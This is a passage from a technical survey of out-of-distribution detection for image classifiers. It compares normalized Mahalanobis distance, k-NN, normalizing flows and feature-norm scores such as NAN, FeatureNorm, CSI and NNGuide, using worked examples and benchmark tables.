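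The third exception is the ordinary ResNet-50, whose average FPR95 rose slightly. FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on the near-OOD sets but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on the far-OOD sets. Average AUROC over all five sets improved from 86.5% to 87.5%. ResNet-101 also improved on the near-OOD sets and worsened on the far-OOD sets, but its overall average improved. Perhaps the lengths of far-OOD vectors helped the raw detector on these networks. Repeating the rescaling experiment on a ResNet could test this.

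#### Synthetic noise images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also devised 17 sets of synthetic images, such as black or single-color ones, as "unit tests" that any detector ought to pass. Many of these images barely activate the network and so produce short feature vectors. Müller and Hein count a test as failed if FPR95 is 10% or more. With SwinV2-B, the raw Mahalanobis distance fails 10 of the 17 tests and the normalized distance fails none. With the SupCon ResNet-50, normalization reduces the number of failures from 17 to zero.

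The improvement varies across networks. Of the 39 networks with published results, 19 now pass every test, up from 4. But a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K still fails 15 tests, down from 16, and a comparable DeiT3-B fails 15, up from 14. Short vectors therefore cannot be the only reason that detectors accept these images.

### Why the Mahalanobis distance beats k-NN on the same vectors

Normalized k-NN and the normalized Mahalanobis distance use the same unit-length vectors, so their results differ only because they measure distance differently. The Mahalanobis distance had the lower average FPR95 on all 44 networks. Comparing directions instead of positions is therefore not enough to get the best results from normalized features.

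The Euclidean distance in k-NN weights deviations equally in every direction, while the Mahalanobis distance scales them by how much ID vectors usually vary in each direction. Suppose ID vectors have a standard deviation of 0.10 around their class mean along one direction and 0.01 along another. An ID vector that is 0.10 from the mean along the first direction is one standard deviation away, while an OOD vector that is 0.05 from the mean along the second is five standard deviations away. Euclidean distance wrongly places the ID vector farther from the mean than the OOD vector.

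With enough reference vectors, k-NN could capture such a shape, because the vectors would fill the wide direction and leave the narrow one empty. In a thousand or more dimensions, the reference set is far too sparse for that, and ordinary variation along the wide directions can make up most of the distance even to a close neighbor.

Besides using covariance, the Mahalanobis detector differs from k-NN in using class labels to compute its means. A third detector in *Mahalanobis++* takes the highest cosine similarity between the test vector and one stored vector per class, so it uses class labels but not covariance. Averaging its published NINCO results over the 44 networks gives an FPR95 of 53.1%, roughly halfway between normalized k-NN (61.5%) and the normalized Mahalanobis distance (42.9%). Replacing individual neighbors with class representatives thus appears to matter nearly as much as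 accounting for covariance.

The choice of k may also have contributed. Müller and Hein used k = 1,000 throughout, as Sun and colleagues recommend for ImageNet. Each class has only about 1,300 training images, so the thousandth neighbor is often at the far edge of the right class or in another class. Tuning k for each network might have narrowed the gap.

The gap was smallest on the SupCon ResNet-50, at 2.5 points, perhaps because SupCon training leaves less for the covariance to correct. Sun and colleagues ran their ablations on this kind of network, which suits k-NN best.

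A more flexible density model does not necessarily perform better. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the same normalized features averaged 56.3%, worse than MSP, although Müller and Hein describe mixtures as a more comprehensive way to model features.

### Independent tests and partial normalization

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated the comparison on 12 transformers with the same five OOD sets. Normalizing the features again lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance, but only from 37.2% to 36.0%, a gain of 1.2 points rather than the earlier 7.6. Normalization helped on ten of the 12 networks. The other two, both vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, each got worse by about 3 points, much like the augreg networks.

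The k-NN detector again did worse than the normalized Mahalanobis distance on every network, but its average of 40.1% was only 4.1 points higher, compared with 14 points in *Mahalanobis++*. The gap is probably smaller partly because the 12 networks include no SupCon or SwinV2 models, on which normalization had some of its largest effects.

Janiak and colleagues also treat normalization as a matter of degree. They replace a feature vector z with

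z / ‖z‖^β,

which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the vector alone and β = 1 gives unit length. At β = 0.5, two vectors of length 30 and 10 become vectors of length 5.5 and 3.2, so the difference shrinks but doesn't vanish. A negative β exaggerates it.

Among values from −2 to 2, the best β varied widely between networks and between OOD sets, and was sometimes negative. Because β must be chosen before any outliers are seen, the paper proposes a rule that uses only ID images. For each β, the rule estimates how many directions the data fill around a typical point and multiplies this by how steeply the within-class variances decline from the largest direction to the smallest. It then picks the β at which this product has its most pronounced turning point.

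The rule brought average FPR95 down to 35.3%, only 0.7 points below full normalization. It also recovered nearly all of the loss on the two transformers that normalization had harmed. Full normalization has the advantage of needing no tuning, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes it as free of hyperparameters.

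Other researchers have adopted the normalized distance and changed its details. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies it to tissue images, but measures the distance to the mean of the predicted class instead of the closest one. *Don't Collapse Your Features* normalizes for numerical reasons, since a single dominant direction of variance can make the covariance matrix hard to invert. It also adds 0.00001 to every variance. The variances of unit-length vectors cannot sum to more than 1, so with 2,048 features they average less than 0.0005. The smallest may well be below 0.00001, and if so, the addition weakens the low-variance directions that the Mahalanobis distance would otherwise emphasize.

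### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow drops the Gaussian assumption altogether. It is an invertible neural network, f, that learns to transform the features into a simple distribution such as a standard normal. The density of a feature vector z is then

p(z) = q(f(z)) · |det(∂f/∂z)|,

where q is the density of the simple distribution and the determinant accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around z. Low density suggests OOD. Despite the name, a flow does not normalize the length of its inputs.

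Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fitted flows to the penultimate features of frozen classifiers without class labels. They trained each flow for one pass over the training data because longer training made detection worse. In one run, AUROC fell from 96.1% after the first pass to 84.4% after a thousand.

One argument for normalization starts from the classifier's final layer. Ignoring the bias, the logits are ‖z‖ · Wᵀẑ, where z is the image's feature vector, ẑ is z scaled to unit length, and W holds the class weights. Wᵀẑ can be interpreted as the agreement between the image and each class, and ‖z‖ as the network's overall confidence. A normalizing flow trained on raw features may assign low density to a clear picture of a cat merely because its feature vector is unusually long. The experiments compare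 AUROC (higher is better) with and without normalization.

| Classifier | OOD set | Raw features | Normalized features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | SVHN (house numbers) | 85.63% | 96.48% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-100 | 57.68% | 85.93% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Textures | 86.95% | 98.20% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | iNaturalist | 49.78% | 81.75% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | SUN | 60.21% | 78.61% |
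| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Places | 58.89% | 72.46% |
| Swin-T (ImageNet) | Textures | 87.87% | 92.94% |
| Swin-T (ImageNet) | iNaturalist | 89.27% | 92.15% |
| Swin-T (ImageNet) | SUN | 82.27% | 81.96% |
| Swin-T (ImageNet) | Places | 79.56% | 77.02% |

Cook and colleagues emphasize the gains on their far-OOD sets, SVHN and Textures. On the two ResNets, however, the gains were larger on the other sets, mainly because the raw flow did so badly there, performing no better than chance on iNaturalist.

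Even after normalization, the flow on the ResNet-50 outperformed MSP only on Textures. On iNaturalist, its AUROC was 81.75%, against 88.39% for MSP. Similarly, normalized k-NN on the cross-entropy ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues had a very low FPR95 on Textures, but not nearly as low on the other datasets. Two quite different ways of estimating density both worked well mainly on Textures, which suggests that the features are the cause.

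Cook and colleagues also trained flows on the normalized features of 80 ImageNet classifiers. AUROC on Textures tended to be higher for networks whose same-class features point in similar directions (correlation 0.72). This compactness was almost uncorrelated with classification accuracy (−0.02), so a more accurate classifier will not necessarily have features that suit this kind of detector.

On Swin-T, a small transformer, normalization improved two results and lowered two. The 0.3-point drop on SUN is too small to mean much, since the three figures that Cook and colleagues give for the normalized flow on SVHN range from 96.06% to 96.99%. The 2.5-point drop on Places is harder to attribute to such variation. The raw flow already worked well on this network, with an AUROC of 89.27% on iNaturalist compared with 49.78% on the ResNet-50, so feature length probably hurt it less.

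## Why the length of a feature vector can reveal an outlier

In many networks, ID images have longer feature vectors than OOD images, so a detector can flag an image whose feature vector has a small norm, without needing a reference set. How well this works depends on the network, the layer and the kind of outlier. L2 normalization discards the norm because differences in length can distort distances, but this also removes any information the norm carries about whether an image is OOD.

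### Does the loss reward long vectors?

In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Park, Chai and colleagues trace the idea to Dhamija, Günther and Boult, who reported in 2018 that ID inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD inputs. Others later found that images of unknown people also tended to have shorter vectors in face recognition.

The simplest explanation is that cross-entropy training rewards long vectors. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the logit of class i, ignoring the bias, as

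‖f‖ · ‖wᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ,

where f is the feature vector, wᵢ is the weight vector of the class and θᵢ is the angle between them. Suppose there are two classes with weight vectors of length 1, and an image's feature vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct class and 0.2 with the other. If its norm is 5, the logits are 4 and 1, and the correct class gets a probability of 95.3%. If its norm is 10, the logits are 8 and 2, and the probability is 99.8%. Lengthening the vector lowers the loss without changing its direction, as long as the network already favors the correct class.

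This explains why training images might acquire long vectors, but not why OOD images wouldn't. OOD images would lack them only if the patterns that produce long vectors are common in the training images and rarer elsewhere. Yu and colleagues assume this when they describe a network's filters as trained to respond to ID images.

Park and colleagues object that the explanation isn't general. They trained a network with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so tends to keep activations small. The network's feature norms shrank during training, yet ID images still clearly had longer vectors than OOD images, so the gap doesn't require norms to grow. The loss could still lead to longer vectors for training images than for other images, even while weight decay shrinks them all.

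A direct reward for length can't explain why the feature norm is also informative in networks whose loss ignores length. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Park and colleagues rescaled the network's final output vector to unit length before computing the logits, so doubling the activations of the last hidden layer would, biases aside, leave the loss unchanged. The L1 norm of that layer (the sum of its absolute activations) still separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of 92.4%. Haas et al. (2023), in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization*, normalized a ResNet's features during training and removed the normalization at test time. The norm then indicated the network's uncertainty well, much better than after ordinary training.

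### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues propose a different explanation: the L1 norm approximates the largest logit of a second classifier implicit in the network's weights. Their argument has three steps.

1. **Write the logits as a matrix times the hidden activations.** The usual activation function, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, which amounts to multiplying each value by 1 or 0. For any one image, the layers after a hidden layer therefore act as a single matrix C, and the logits are Ca, where a is the vector of hidden activations. C depends on the image because different images switch on different units. For the last hidden layer, C is just the matrix of final weights and is the same for every image.

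2. **Keep only the signs of the matrix.** Replacing every positive entry of C with +1 and every other entry with −1 gives a matrix B. The products s = Ba are the logits of what Park and colleagues call the hidden classifier. Its logit for a class is the sum of the activations with positive weights for that class, minus the sum of the rest.

3. **Assume that training aligns the signs.** Suppose a unit is active exactly when its weight for the correct class y is positive. The hidden logit s_y then adds up every activation and subtracts nothing, so it equals the L1 norm. No other class can have a larger hidden logit, because no sum of these activations with plus and minus signs can exceed the L1 norm.

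For example, suppose a hidden layer has four units and an ID image produces the activations (3, 0, 2, 0). The signs of the weights are (+, −, +, −) for the correct class and (−, +, +, −) for the other class. The hidden logits are 3 + 2 = 5 for the correct class and −3 + 2 = −1 for the other. The L1 norm of the activations is also 5.

When the signs do not match perfectly, the theorem bounds the error for any class k:

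0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − s_k ≤ ‖a‖_∞ · ‖sign(a) − b_k‖₁.

Here ‖a‖_∞ is the largest activation, sign(a) is +1 for active units and −1 for the others, and b_k is the row of B for class k. Each unit where sign(a) and b_k differ adds 2 to the last factor. For the second class in the example, two signs differ, so the bound is 3 × 4 = 12, while the actual difference is 6. With ReLU, the difference is exactly twice the total activation of the units whose weights for the class are negative. The bound can be very loose in a layer of 2,048 units, where a few hundred mismatches may push it above the norm.

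#### What the theorem leaves open

Park and colleagues add a corollary because the theorem doesn't show that OOD images have short feature vectors. Under the corollary, if an OOD image's largest hidden logit, plus an error term, is below the largest hidden logit of every ID image, then its feature vector has a smaller L1 norm than theirs. To argue that OOD images do have low hidden logits, they cite earlier theory about classifier confidence, which has its own conditions. The argument therefore depends on classifiers being less confident on OOD images, but classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar images.

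The L1 norm can't be smaller than any hidden logit, so high confidence guarantees a long vector, but a vector can also be long when confidence is low. If an OOD image produces the activations (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) in the network above, both hidden logits are zero but the L1 norm is 6, larger than the ID image's 5. An image that weakly activates the features of many classes can have a large L1 norm without resembling any class.

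The same two vectors show that the choice of norm matters. The L2 norm is 3.6 for the ID image and 3.0 for the OOD image, so it orders them correctly. Park and colleagues argue that the norms behave similarly because each bounds the other, but the bounds are wide. With 2,048 units, the L1 norm can be from 1 to about 45 times the L2 norm. L2 normalization discards the L2 norm, so the theorem applies only indirectly to the information lost.

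#### Measurements on trained networks

Park and colleagues tested this explanation on a network with five hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10. During 200 passes through the data, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident. The mismatch in signs shrank, and so did the difference between the L1 norm and the largest hidden logit.

They also used the largest hidden logit itself as an OOD score on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Its average AUROC over five test sets was 94.2%, compared with 92.4% for the L1 norm. This supports the link to confidence, although the norm seems to be a slightly worse detector than the logit it approximates.

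### Training on five kinds of labels

The theorem applies whatever the classes mean. If it explains why the norm reveals outliers, the norm should separate ID from OOD images even when the labels are meaningless, as long as the network learns to tell the classes apart. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five labeling schemes and used the L1 norm of the last hidden layer to distinguish six kinds of OOD images, first from the training images and then from new CIFAR-10 images.

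| Labels | Separates OOD from training images? | Works about as well with new ID images? |
|---|---|---|
| True categories | Yes | Yes |
| One label per image, with augmented copies | Yes | Yes |
| One label per image, no augmentation | Yes | No |
| Random choice of two labels | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | Yes, but equally poor |

Augmented copies are altered versions of an image, such as crops, that share its label. Training on them is a common form of self-supervised learning, which uses no human labels.

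When the labels are random, the network can only memorize them, and its feature norm then separates the training images from all others, including new CIFAR-10 images. The norm therefore doesn't separate new CIFAR-10 images well from outliers. For the norm to generalize, images in the same class need to have something in common, as they do when the classes are true categories or sets of augmented copies. When every image has the same label, the network has no classes to distinguish, and the norm is uninformative even for training images.

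Park and colleagues also measured the entropy of each unit's on-off state across ID images, which is highest when half the images activate the unit. Consistent with this account, the average entropy and the norm's AUROC rose together during training in the four schemes with more than one class. When every image had the same label, the entropy collapsed because nearly every image produced the same activation pattern. Both quantities change as training proceeds, so their correlation doesn't establish that diverse activation patterns cause better detection.

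The experiment explains why the norm can work on networks trained without categories, but it covers only one architecture and one small dataset. Most of its OOD test sets are also quite different from CIFAR-10.

### Counting the active units

ReLU sets inactive units to zero, so they add nothing to the L1 norm. Yet the theorem suggests that switching off the right units is part of recognizing an image. Park and colleagues found that ID images do leave more units inactive than OOD images, and they built this into a score called the negative-aware norm (NAN):

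NAN(a) = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₀,

where ‖a‖₀ is the number of units with positive activation. With ReLU, NAN is the average activation of the active units. In the four-unit example, it is 5/2 = 2.5 for the ID image and 6/4 = 1.5 for the OOD image, which corrects the order given by the L1 norm.

The benefit depends greatly on where the score is computed. Some of the networks have a projection head, the small extra network that contrastive training adds after the usual feature vector. These are averages over the OOD test sets, with the L1 norm as the baseline:

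| Network and layer | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, NAN | FPR95, L1 norm | FPR95, NAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), hidden layer of projection head | 92.43% | 94.94% | 43.02% | 30.08% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), usual feature vector | 93.27% | 93.56% | 40.42% | 38.86% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), hidden layer of projection head | 57.99% | 92.32% | 95.22% | 31.59% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), usual feature vector | 87.09% | 86.33% | 44.67% | 46.56% |

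The large gain on ImageNet, from an AUROC of 57.99% to 92.32%, occurs in the hidden layer of the projection head, but the k-NN detector normally uses the feature vector before this head. For that vector, the plain L1 norm already reaches 87.09%, and dividing by the number of active units lowers the AUROC slightly. The two ImageNet rows may come from differently trained networks, since the paper uses some ResNet-50s trained with cross-entropy and others trained with SupCon.

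Park and colleagues suggest that average pooling explains the difference between the layers. A ResNet-50 computes each number in its feature vector by averaging a 7 × 7 grid of activations. The average is zero only if all 49 activations are zero, so the count of active units is less informative. Averaging also makes the theorem's assumption harder to satisfy, because a unit that is active for nearly every image can't match the weight signs of classes for which it should be off.

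In the projection head, the number of nonzero activations, ‖a‖₀, accounts for most of NAN's performance. A score based only on 1/‖a‖₀ has an average AUROC of 91.5% over the four usual ImageNet test sets, almost as high as NAN's 92.3%. NAN's ImageNet result is therefore poor evidence that length alone reveals outliers. On CIFAR-10, the L1 norm is already a good score, and adding the count improves it less.

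NAN and k-NN make quite different errors on the SupCon ResNet-50. Their FPR95 values in Park and colleagues' tests are:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAN | 15.86% | 29.81% | 37.21% | 43.46% |
| k-NN | 38.25% | 58.19% | 61.80% | 19.29% |

NAN does much better than k-NN on plants and scenes but much worse on textures. Park and colleagues attribute this weakness to the classifier's overconfidence, which affects scores based on its confidence. On this network, the size and number of activations evidently provide information that the k-NN distance does not capture.

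NAN also works without category labels, as expected from the labeling experiment. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with self-supervision (MoCo-v2), NAN's average FPR95 was 51.08%, compared with 65.01% for k-NN.

### Finding the layer where the norm is informative

Yu and colleagues found that the last block of layers can be a poor place to measure the feature norm. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, OOD images strongly activated this block, so their norms overlapped with those of ID images. One block earlier, the OOD norms were small and the two groups were easier to separate. Yu and colleagues therefore used a test to choose the block instead of always using the last one.

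Each block outputs a stack of grids called channels. Their score, FeatureNorm, sets negative values to zero, takes the L2 norm of each channel's grid and averages over the M channels:

FeatureNorm = (1/M) · Σᵢ √(Σ max(zᵢ, 0)²),

where zᵢ stands for the values in channel i and the inner sum runs over positions in the grid. This isn't the norm of the pooled feature vector. Squaring before summing gives more weight to a strong response at one position than to the same total spread over many.

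To choose a block without OOD data, the method cuts each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffles the pieces. The shuffled images keep local texture but lose the shape of the object. For each block, the method divides the FeatureNorm of the original image by that of its shuffled version and averages the result over the training images. It picks the block with the largest average, called NormRatio. Yu and colleagues report these average FPR95 values:

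| Network | Training set | Selected block | Energy | FeatureNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | second to last | 29.66% | 25.67% |
| WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | second to last | 28.65% | 13.53% |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | third to last | 46.46% | 39.34% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | second to last | 58.41% | 35.45% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | last | 53.53% | 27.55% |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | last | 61.61% | 35.64% |

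FeatureNorm has the lower average on all six networks, though the energy score with truncated activations does even better on ResNet-50 (31.43%). The last block was the best choice for two of the networks, so the norm does not always fail there.

Yu and colleagues also isolated the effect of length on the CIFAR-10 networks. They computed the energy score after replacing the norm of the last block with that of the selected block. FPR95 fell from 29.66% to 17.59% on ResNet-18 and from 46.46% to 35.42% on VGG11. The directions stayed the same, so the original lengths must have caused part of the error.

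#### Image complexity

FeatureNorm's performance varies widely between test sets, which its averages don't show. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, its FPR95 is 0.07% on cropped scenes from LSUN and 7.13% on house numbers, but 62.54% on Places. The energy score does better on Places, at 43.67%.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of detail in the images. Early layers respond to edges, so a busy image produces strong activations whether or not its content is familiar. Later layers respond to more abstract patterns and can reduce the norm of a busy OOD image, but a shallow network has few such layers. Simple images, such as house numbers, activate most blocks weakly. FeatureNorm therefore partly measures visual complexity, and it may flag a plain ID image while accepting a detailed OOD one.

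The order of layers within a block matters too. A standard ResNet block applies batch normalization after each convolution, rescaling activations using statistics from the training data. Yu and colleagues argue that this order can inflate the activations of OOD images. When they moved batch normalization before the convolution in ResNet-18, the FPR95 of FeatureNorm fell from 62.54% to 49.30% on Places and from 25.67% to 21.03% on average, but rose from 31.18% to 36.89% on Textures.

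#### Conflicting results about depth

Park and colleagues found that the norm's AUROC on a ResNet-18 improved with depth, which seems to conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues. But the two groups trained their networks differently. Park and colleagues added a projection head and normalized its output during training, and they trained the CIFAR-10 networks used in their main tests for 800 passes through the data. Yu and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 for 100 passes. The groups also measured different norms. A direct comparison would have to vary these choices one at a time.

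### When outliers have longer vectors

OOD images sometimes have larger feature norms than ID images, as Yu and colleagues found for detailed OOD images in the early blocks of their CIFAR-10 networks. A detector that flags small norms in those blocks would tend to do worse than chance on such images, with an AUROC below 50%. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein state that the pattern Park and colleagues described doesn't hold in general, and that the evidence for it comes mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time.

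This criticism applies more to the CIFAR-10 experiments than to the ImageNet ones, where Park and colleagues used publicly available ResNet-50s. But the ImageNet tests mostly used images of plants, scenes and textures as outliers. NINCO's images resemble the training categories more closely, so they may activate the network more strongly. This is consistent with the hidden-classifier theorem, because an image can have a large L1 norm even when no class has a high hidden logit.

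On the SwinV2-B transformer, a large fraction of NINCO images have comparatively short feature vectors. This doesn't make the norm a good detector for that model, because the average norm also differs strongly between ImageNet classes. A single cutoff would flag many ordinary images from classes with short vectors and could miss an OOD image whose norm is typical of another class.

*DAVIS* reports a more recent result, from a smaller network, that is consistent with the original observation. In most units of a ResNet-18's penultimate layer, the average activation is higher for CIFAR-10 images, which are ID, than for Textures images. The gap is larger when the maximum over each unit's grid replaces the average, so average pooling obscures part of the difference. As in the earlier results on small images, the outliers here look very different from the training data.

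*DAVIS* also replaces each average with the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation over the grid. With k-NN on an ImageNet Swin-B transformer, this lowered average FPR95 from 69.14% to 37.17%. The replacement lengthens the vectors but also changes their direction, and the paper defines k-NN without normalization, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from length.

#### A reference point other than zero

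A feature vector's norm is its distance from the origin, which may not be the best point to measure from. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes how OOD features concentrate around a particular point in feature space, and scores an image by its distance from that point. If the point is near the origin, this score is almost the same as the norm. If it isn't, OOD vectors can be long and still be close to that point, so the norm could fail even when the distance from the point works.

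### Conditions for using the norm

Some architectures remove most of the information in the norm. A vision transformer, for example, typically ends with layer normalization, which gives each vector a fixed mean and variance before applying a learned rescaling. Park and colleagues therefore added a projection head to a ViT-B/16 and trained only the head on ImageNet. The L1 norm of the head's hidden layer had an average AUROC of only 63.78%, while NAN reached 85.57%, about the same as k-NN on the transformer's original output (85.90%).

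The layer has to be tested as well, since neighboring layers can give very different results. On the SupCon ResNet-50, the L1 norm of the projection head's hidden layer has an AUROC of 57.99%, while the L2 norm of the 128-dimensional vector computed from that layer has an AUROC of 84.09%. This comparison changes both the layer and the type of norm, so either could be responsible for the difference.

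A quick first test of a layer is to compare the feature norms of training images with those of shuffled copies. If the norms are about the same, the layer probably isn't suitable. A large gap is encouraging but not sufficient, because shuffled images contain no intact objects, while an outlier may be a clear photograph of an unfamiliar animal. Comparing the norms of held-out images across classes also helps, since large differences between classes would make a single cutoff a poor choice.

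The norm is most promising when the expected outliers are visually simple, such as blank frames from a faulty camera, and the network has learned in training to distinguish groups of related images. It is probably less reliable for outliers that resemble the training categories, so a norm score needs testing on real examples of such outliers before anyone uses it to detect them.

Length and direction can also carry overlapping information. Cook and colleagues found that a normalizing flow trained on normalized features tended to assign higher densities to images with longer original vectors. Normalization had removed the lengths from the flow's input, so images with more typical directions must also tend to have longer vectors. The correlation was absent for a flow trained on raw features.

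Even where ID vectors are reliably longer, skipping normalization is a poor way to use length, because raw k-NN distance tends to be larger for longer vectors, which makes them look more like outliers. To benefit from the norm, a detector has to measure it separately from the distance.

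## Scores that use both length and direction

The four designs below combine similarity to the training data with a separate measure of length. They differ in where the length comes from and how much it affects the score.

### Multiplying similarity by the norm

The simplest combination comes from work on recognizing novel images without class labels. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, trained a ResNet-18 with a self-supervised contrastive loss, which pulls two altered copies of an image together and pushes other images away. They then scored a test image x by

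s(x) = maxₘ cos(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖,

where z is the output of the network's projection layer and the xₘ are the training images. A higher score suggests ID. The first factor is a k-NN score with k = 1, and the second brings back the length that cosine similarity ignores.

ID vectors probably get longer during training as a side effect of the training steps, as explained under training-time normalization below. Tack and colleagues suggest that training lengthens them because this is an easy way to lower the loss, but that can't be quite right, because the loss depends only on cosines, which don't change when a vector gets longer.

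The full CSI method (short for "contrasting shifted instances") adds rotated images. Training teaches the network to treat a rotated copy as a different image and to recognize the rotation. The full score sums s(x) over four rotations, with weights that balance them, plus a term from the rotation classifier. It also averages over random alterations of the image.

These additions account for a good part of the published results. On a benchmark that treats one CIFAR-10 class as ID and the other nine as OOD, the full method has an average AUROC of 94.3%. The simple product reaches 91.3% on the same network and 87.9% on a network trained without the rotated images. On textures that look much the same at any angle, training with rotated images led to worse detection than ordinary contrastive training.

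### When length or direction misleads

Suppose an ID image has a feature vector of norm 20 and a cosine similarity of 0.90 to its nearest training vector. One OOD image looks ID by direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, but its vector is short. Another looks ID by length, with a norm of 24, but its direction is unusual. The table gives two combined scores for each image, the product used in CSI and the k-NN distance divided by the norm.

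| Test image | Cosine | Norm | Normalized k-NN distance | Cosine × norm | Distance ÷ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.90 | 20 | 0.45 | 18.0 | 0.022 |
| OOD, misleading direction | 0.95 | 6 | 0.32 | 5.7 | 0.053 |
| OOD, misleading length | 0.50 | 24 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 0.042 |

The k-NN distance alone ranks the first OOD image as more ID-like than the ID image, and the norm alone does the same for the second. Both combined scores rank all three images correctly, since ID images should have a large product and a small quotient.

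The quotient gives direction more weight relative to length than the CSI product does. A rise in cosine from 0.90 to 0.95 is only a 6% increase, but it reduces the distance by 29%. If the first OOD image had a norm of 16 instead of 6, its product would be 15.2, still below the ID image's 18.0. Its quotient would be 0.020, which is lower than the ID image's 0.022, so only the quotient would rank the two images in the wrong order. If the second OOD image had a norm of 40, its product would be 20.0 and its quotient 0.025, so only the product would rank it wrongly against the ID image.

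### Dividing the k-NN distance by the negative-aware norm

Park and colleagues use the second kind of combination. They divide the k-NN distance r_k(x) by the negative-aware norm (NAN), which is the average size of the active units in a hidden layer:

r_k(x) / NAN(x).

A large value suggests OOD. They also combined NAN with activation truncation (ReAct), which caps unusually high activations. These are the averages for a ResNet-50 trained with SupCon on ImageNet, over the four usual test sets:

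| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 44.38% | 90.27% |
| NAN | 31.59% | 92.32% |
| NAN and k-NN | 29.26% | 92.99% |
| NAN and ReAct | 29.23% | 93.91% |
| NAN, ReAct and k-NN | 24.94% | 94.37% |

Adding k-NN to NAN lowers FPR95 by 2.3 points, and adding ReAct lowers it by 2.4. Adding both lowers it by 6.7, more than the two separate gains combined, so the distance is more useful here once the activations have been truncated. The choice of distance seems to matter less. In the full combination of NAN, ReAct and k-NN, replacing k-NN with SSD, a Mahalanobis-type distance that needs no class labels, gives an FPR95 of 24.57%.

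Combining the scores could help because k-NN does better than NAN on Textures and worse on the other three sets. Choosing the better score for each test set would give an average of 25.5%. Dividing one score by the other gives 29.26%, so it achieves less than half of that possible improvement over NAN alone.

Division can also hurt when one score is much better than the other. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, k-NN has an FPR95 of 3.0% on house numbers, NAN has 22.0%, and the combined score has 8.8%. Averaged over five test sets, however, the combined score is slightly better than either (33.2%, against 35.7% for k-NN and 38.1% for NAN).

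On the one-class CIFAR-10 benchmark, the k-NN score divided by NAN reaches an AUROC of 94.3% without rotated images, matching the full CSI method, which uses them. Rotations therefore aren't essential to reaching that AUROC, but the networks were trained differently, so the match doesn't show that the two scores are equally good.

The ImageNet figures are weaker evidence for length than they look, because the number of active units accounts for most of NAN's performance there.

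### Nearest Neighbor Guidance

A classifier's own score also contains information about length, since longer feature vectors usually produce higher energy scores. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply such a score by a measure of similarity to the training data. Their method, NNGuide, computes

S(x) = E(x) · G(x), with G(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ Eᵢ cos(zᵢ, z).

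Here E(x) is the energy score of the test image, z is its feature vector, and Eᵢ and zᵢ are the energy score and feature vector of a training image. The sum runs over the k training images with the largest values of Eᵢ cos(zᵢ, z). By default, k is 10 and the reference set is a random 1% of the training images.

The choice of neighbors therefore depends on confidence as well as angle. A training image with an energy score of 20 and a cosine of 0.6 contributes 12 to the sum, while a closer image with an energy score of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 contributes 9.

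Each factor is meant to compensate for the other's errors. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be suitably uncertain about a fox, which falls between them, but overconfident about an image that resembles nothing in its training data. A distance score handles the second image well but may miss the fox. Multiplying the two scores should give both images low values, provided that the energy score is never negative. If the energy score were negative, greater similarity would lower the product.

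Park, Jung and Teoh tested four ImageNet classifiers on the four usual test sets and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Network | Energy | k-NN | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.01% | 42.73% | 27.81% |
| MobileNet | 88.70% | 74.24% | 65.92% |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.44% | 54.45% | 34.20% |
| RegNet-Y/16GF | 24.73% | 31.26% | 16.53% |

NNGuide did better than both of the scores it combines on every network. With truncated activations, its average FPR95 on the ResNet-50 fell to 19.72% over the four usual sets, compared with 32.69% for energy with truncation. Its advantage over energy was much smaller on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where NNGuide had an FPR95 of 64.56% and energy 66.27%. Park, Jung and Teoh attribute this to the network's poor features and logits.

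#### How much of the gain comes from length

NNGuide changes several things at once. The ablations on the ResNet-50 separate some of them:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| k-NN | 42.73% |
| Average cosine similarity to the neighbors | 43.96% |
| Average cosine similarity × energy of the test image | 36.23% |
| G(x) alone | 30.31% |
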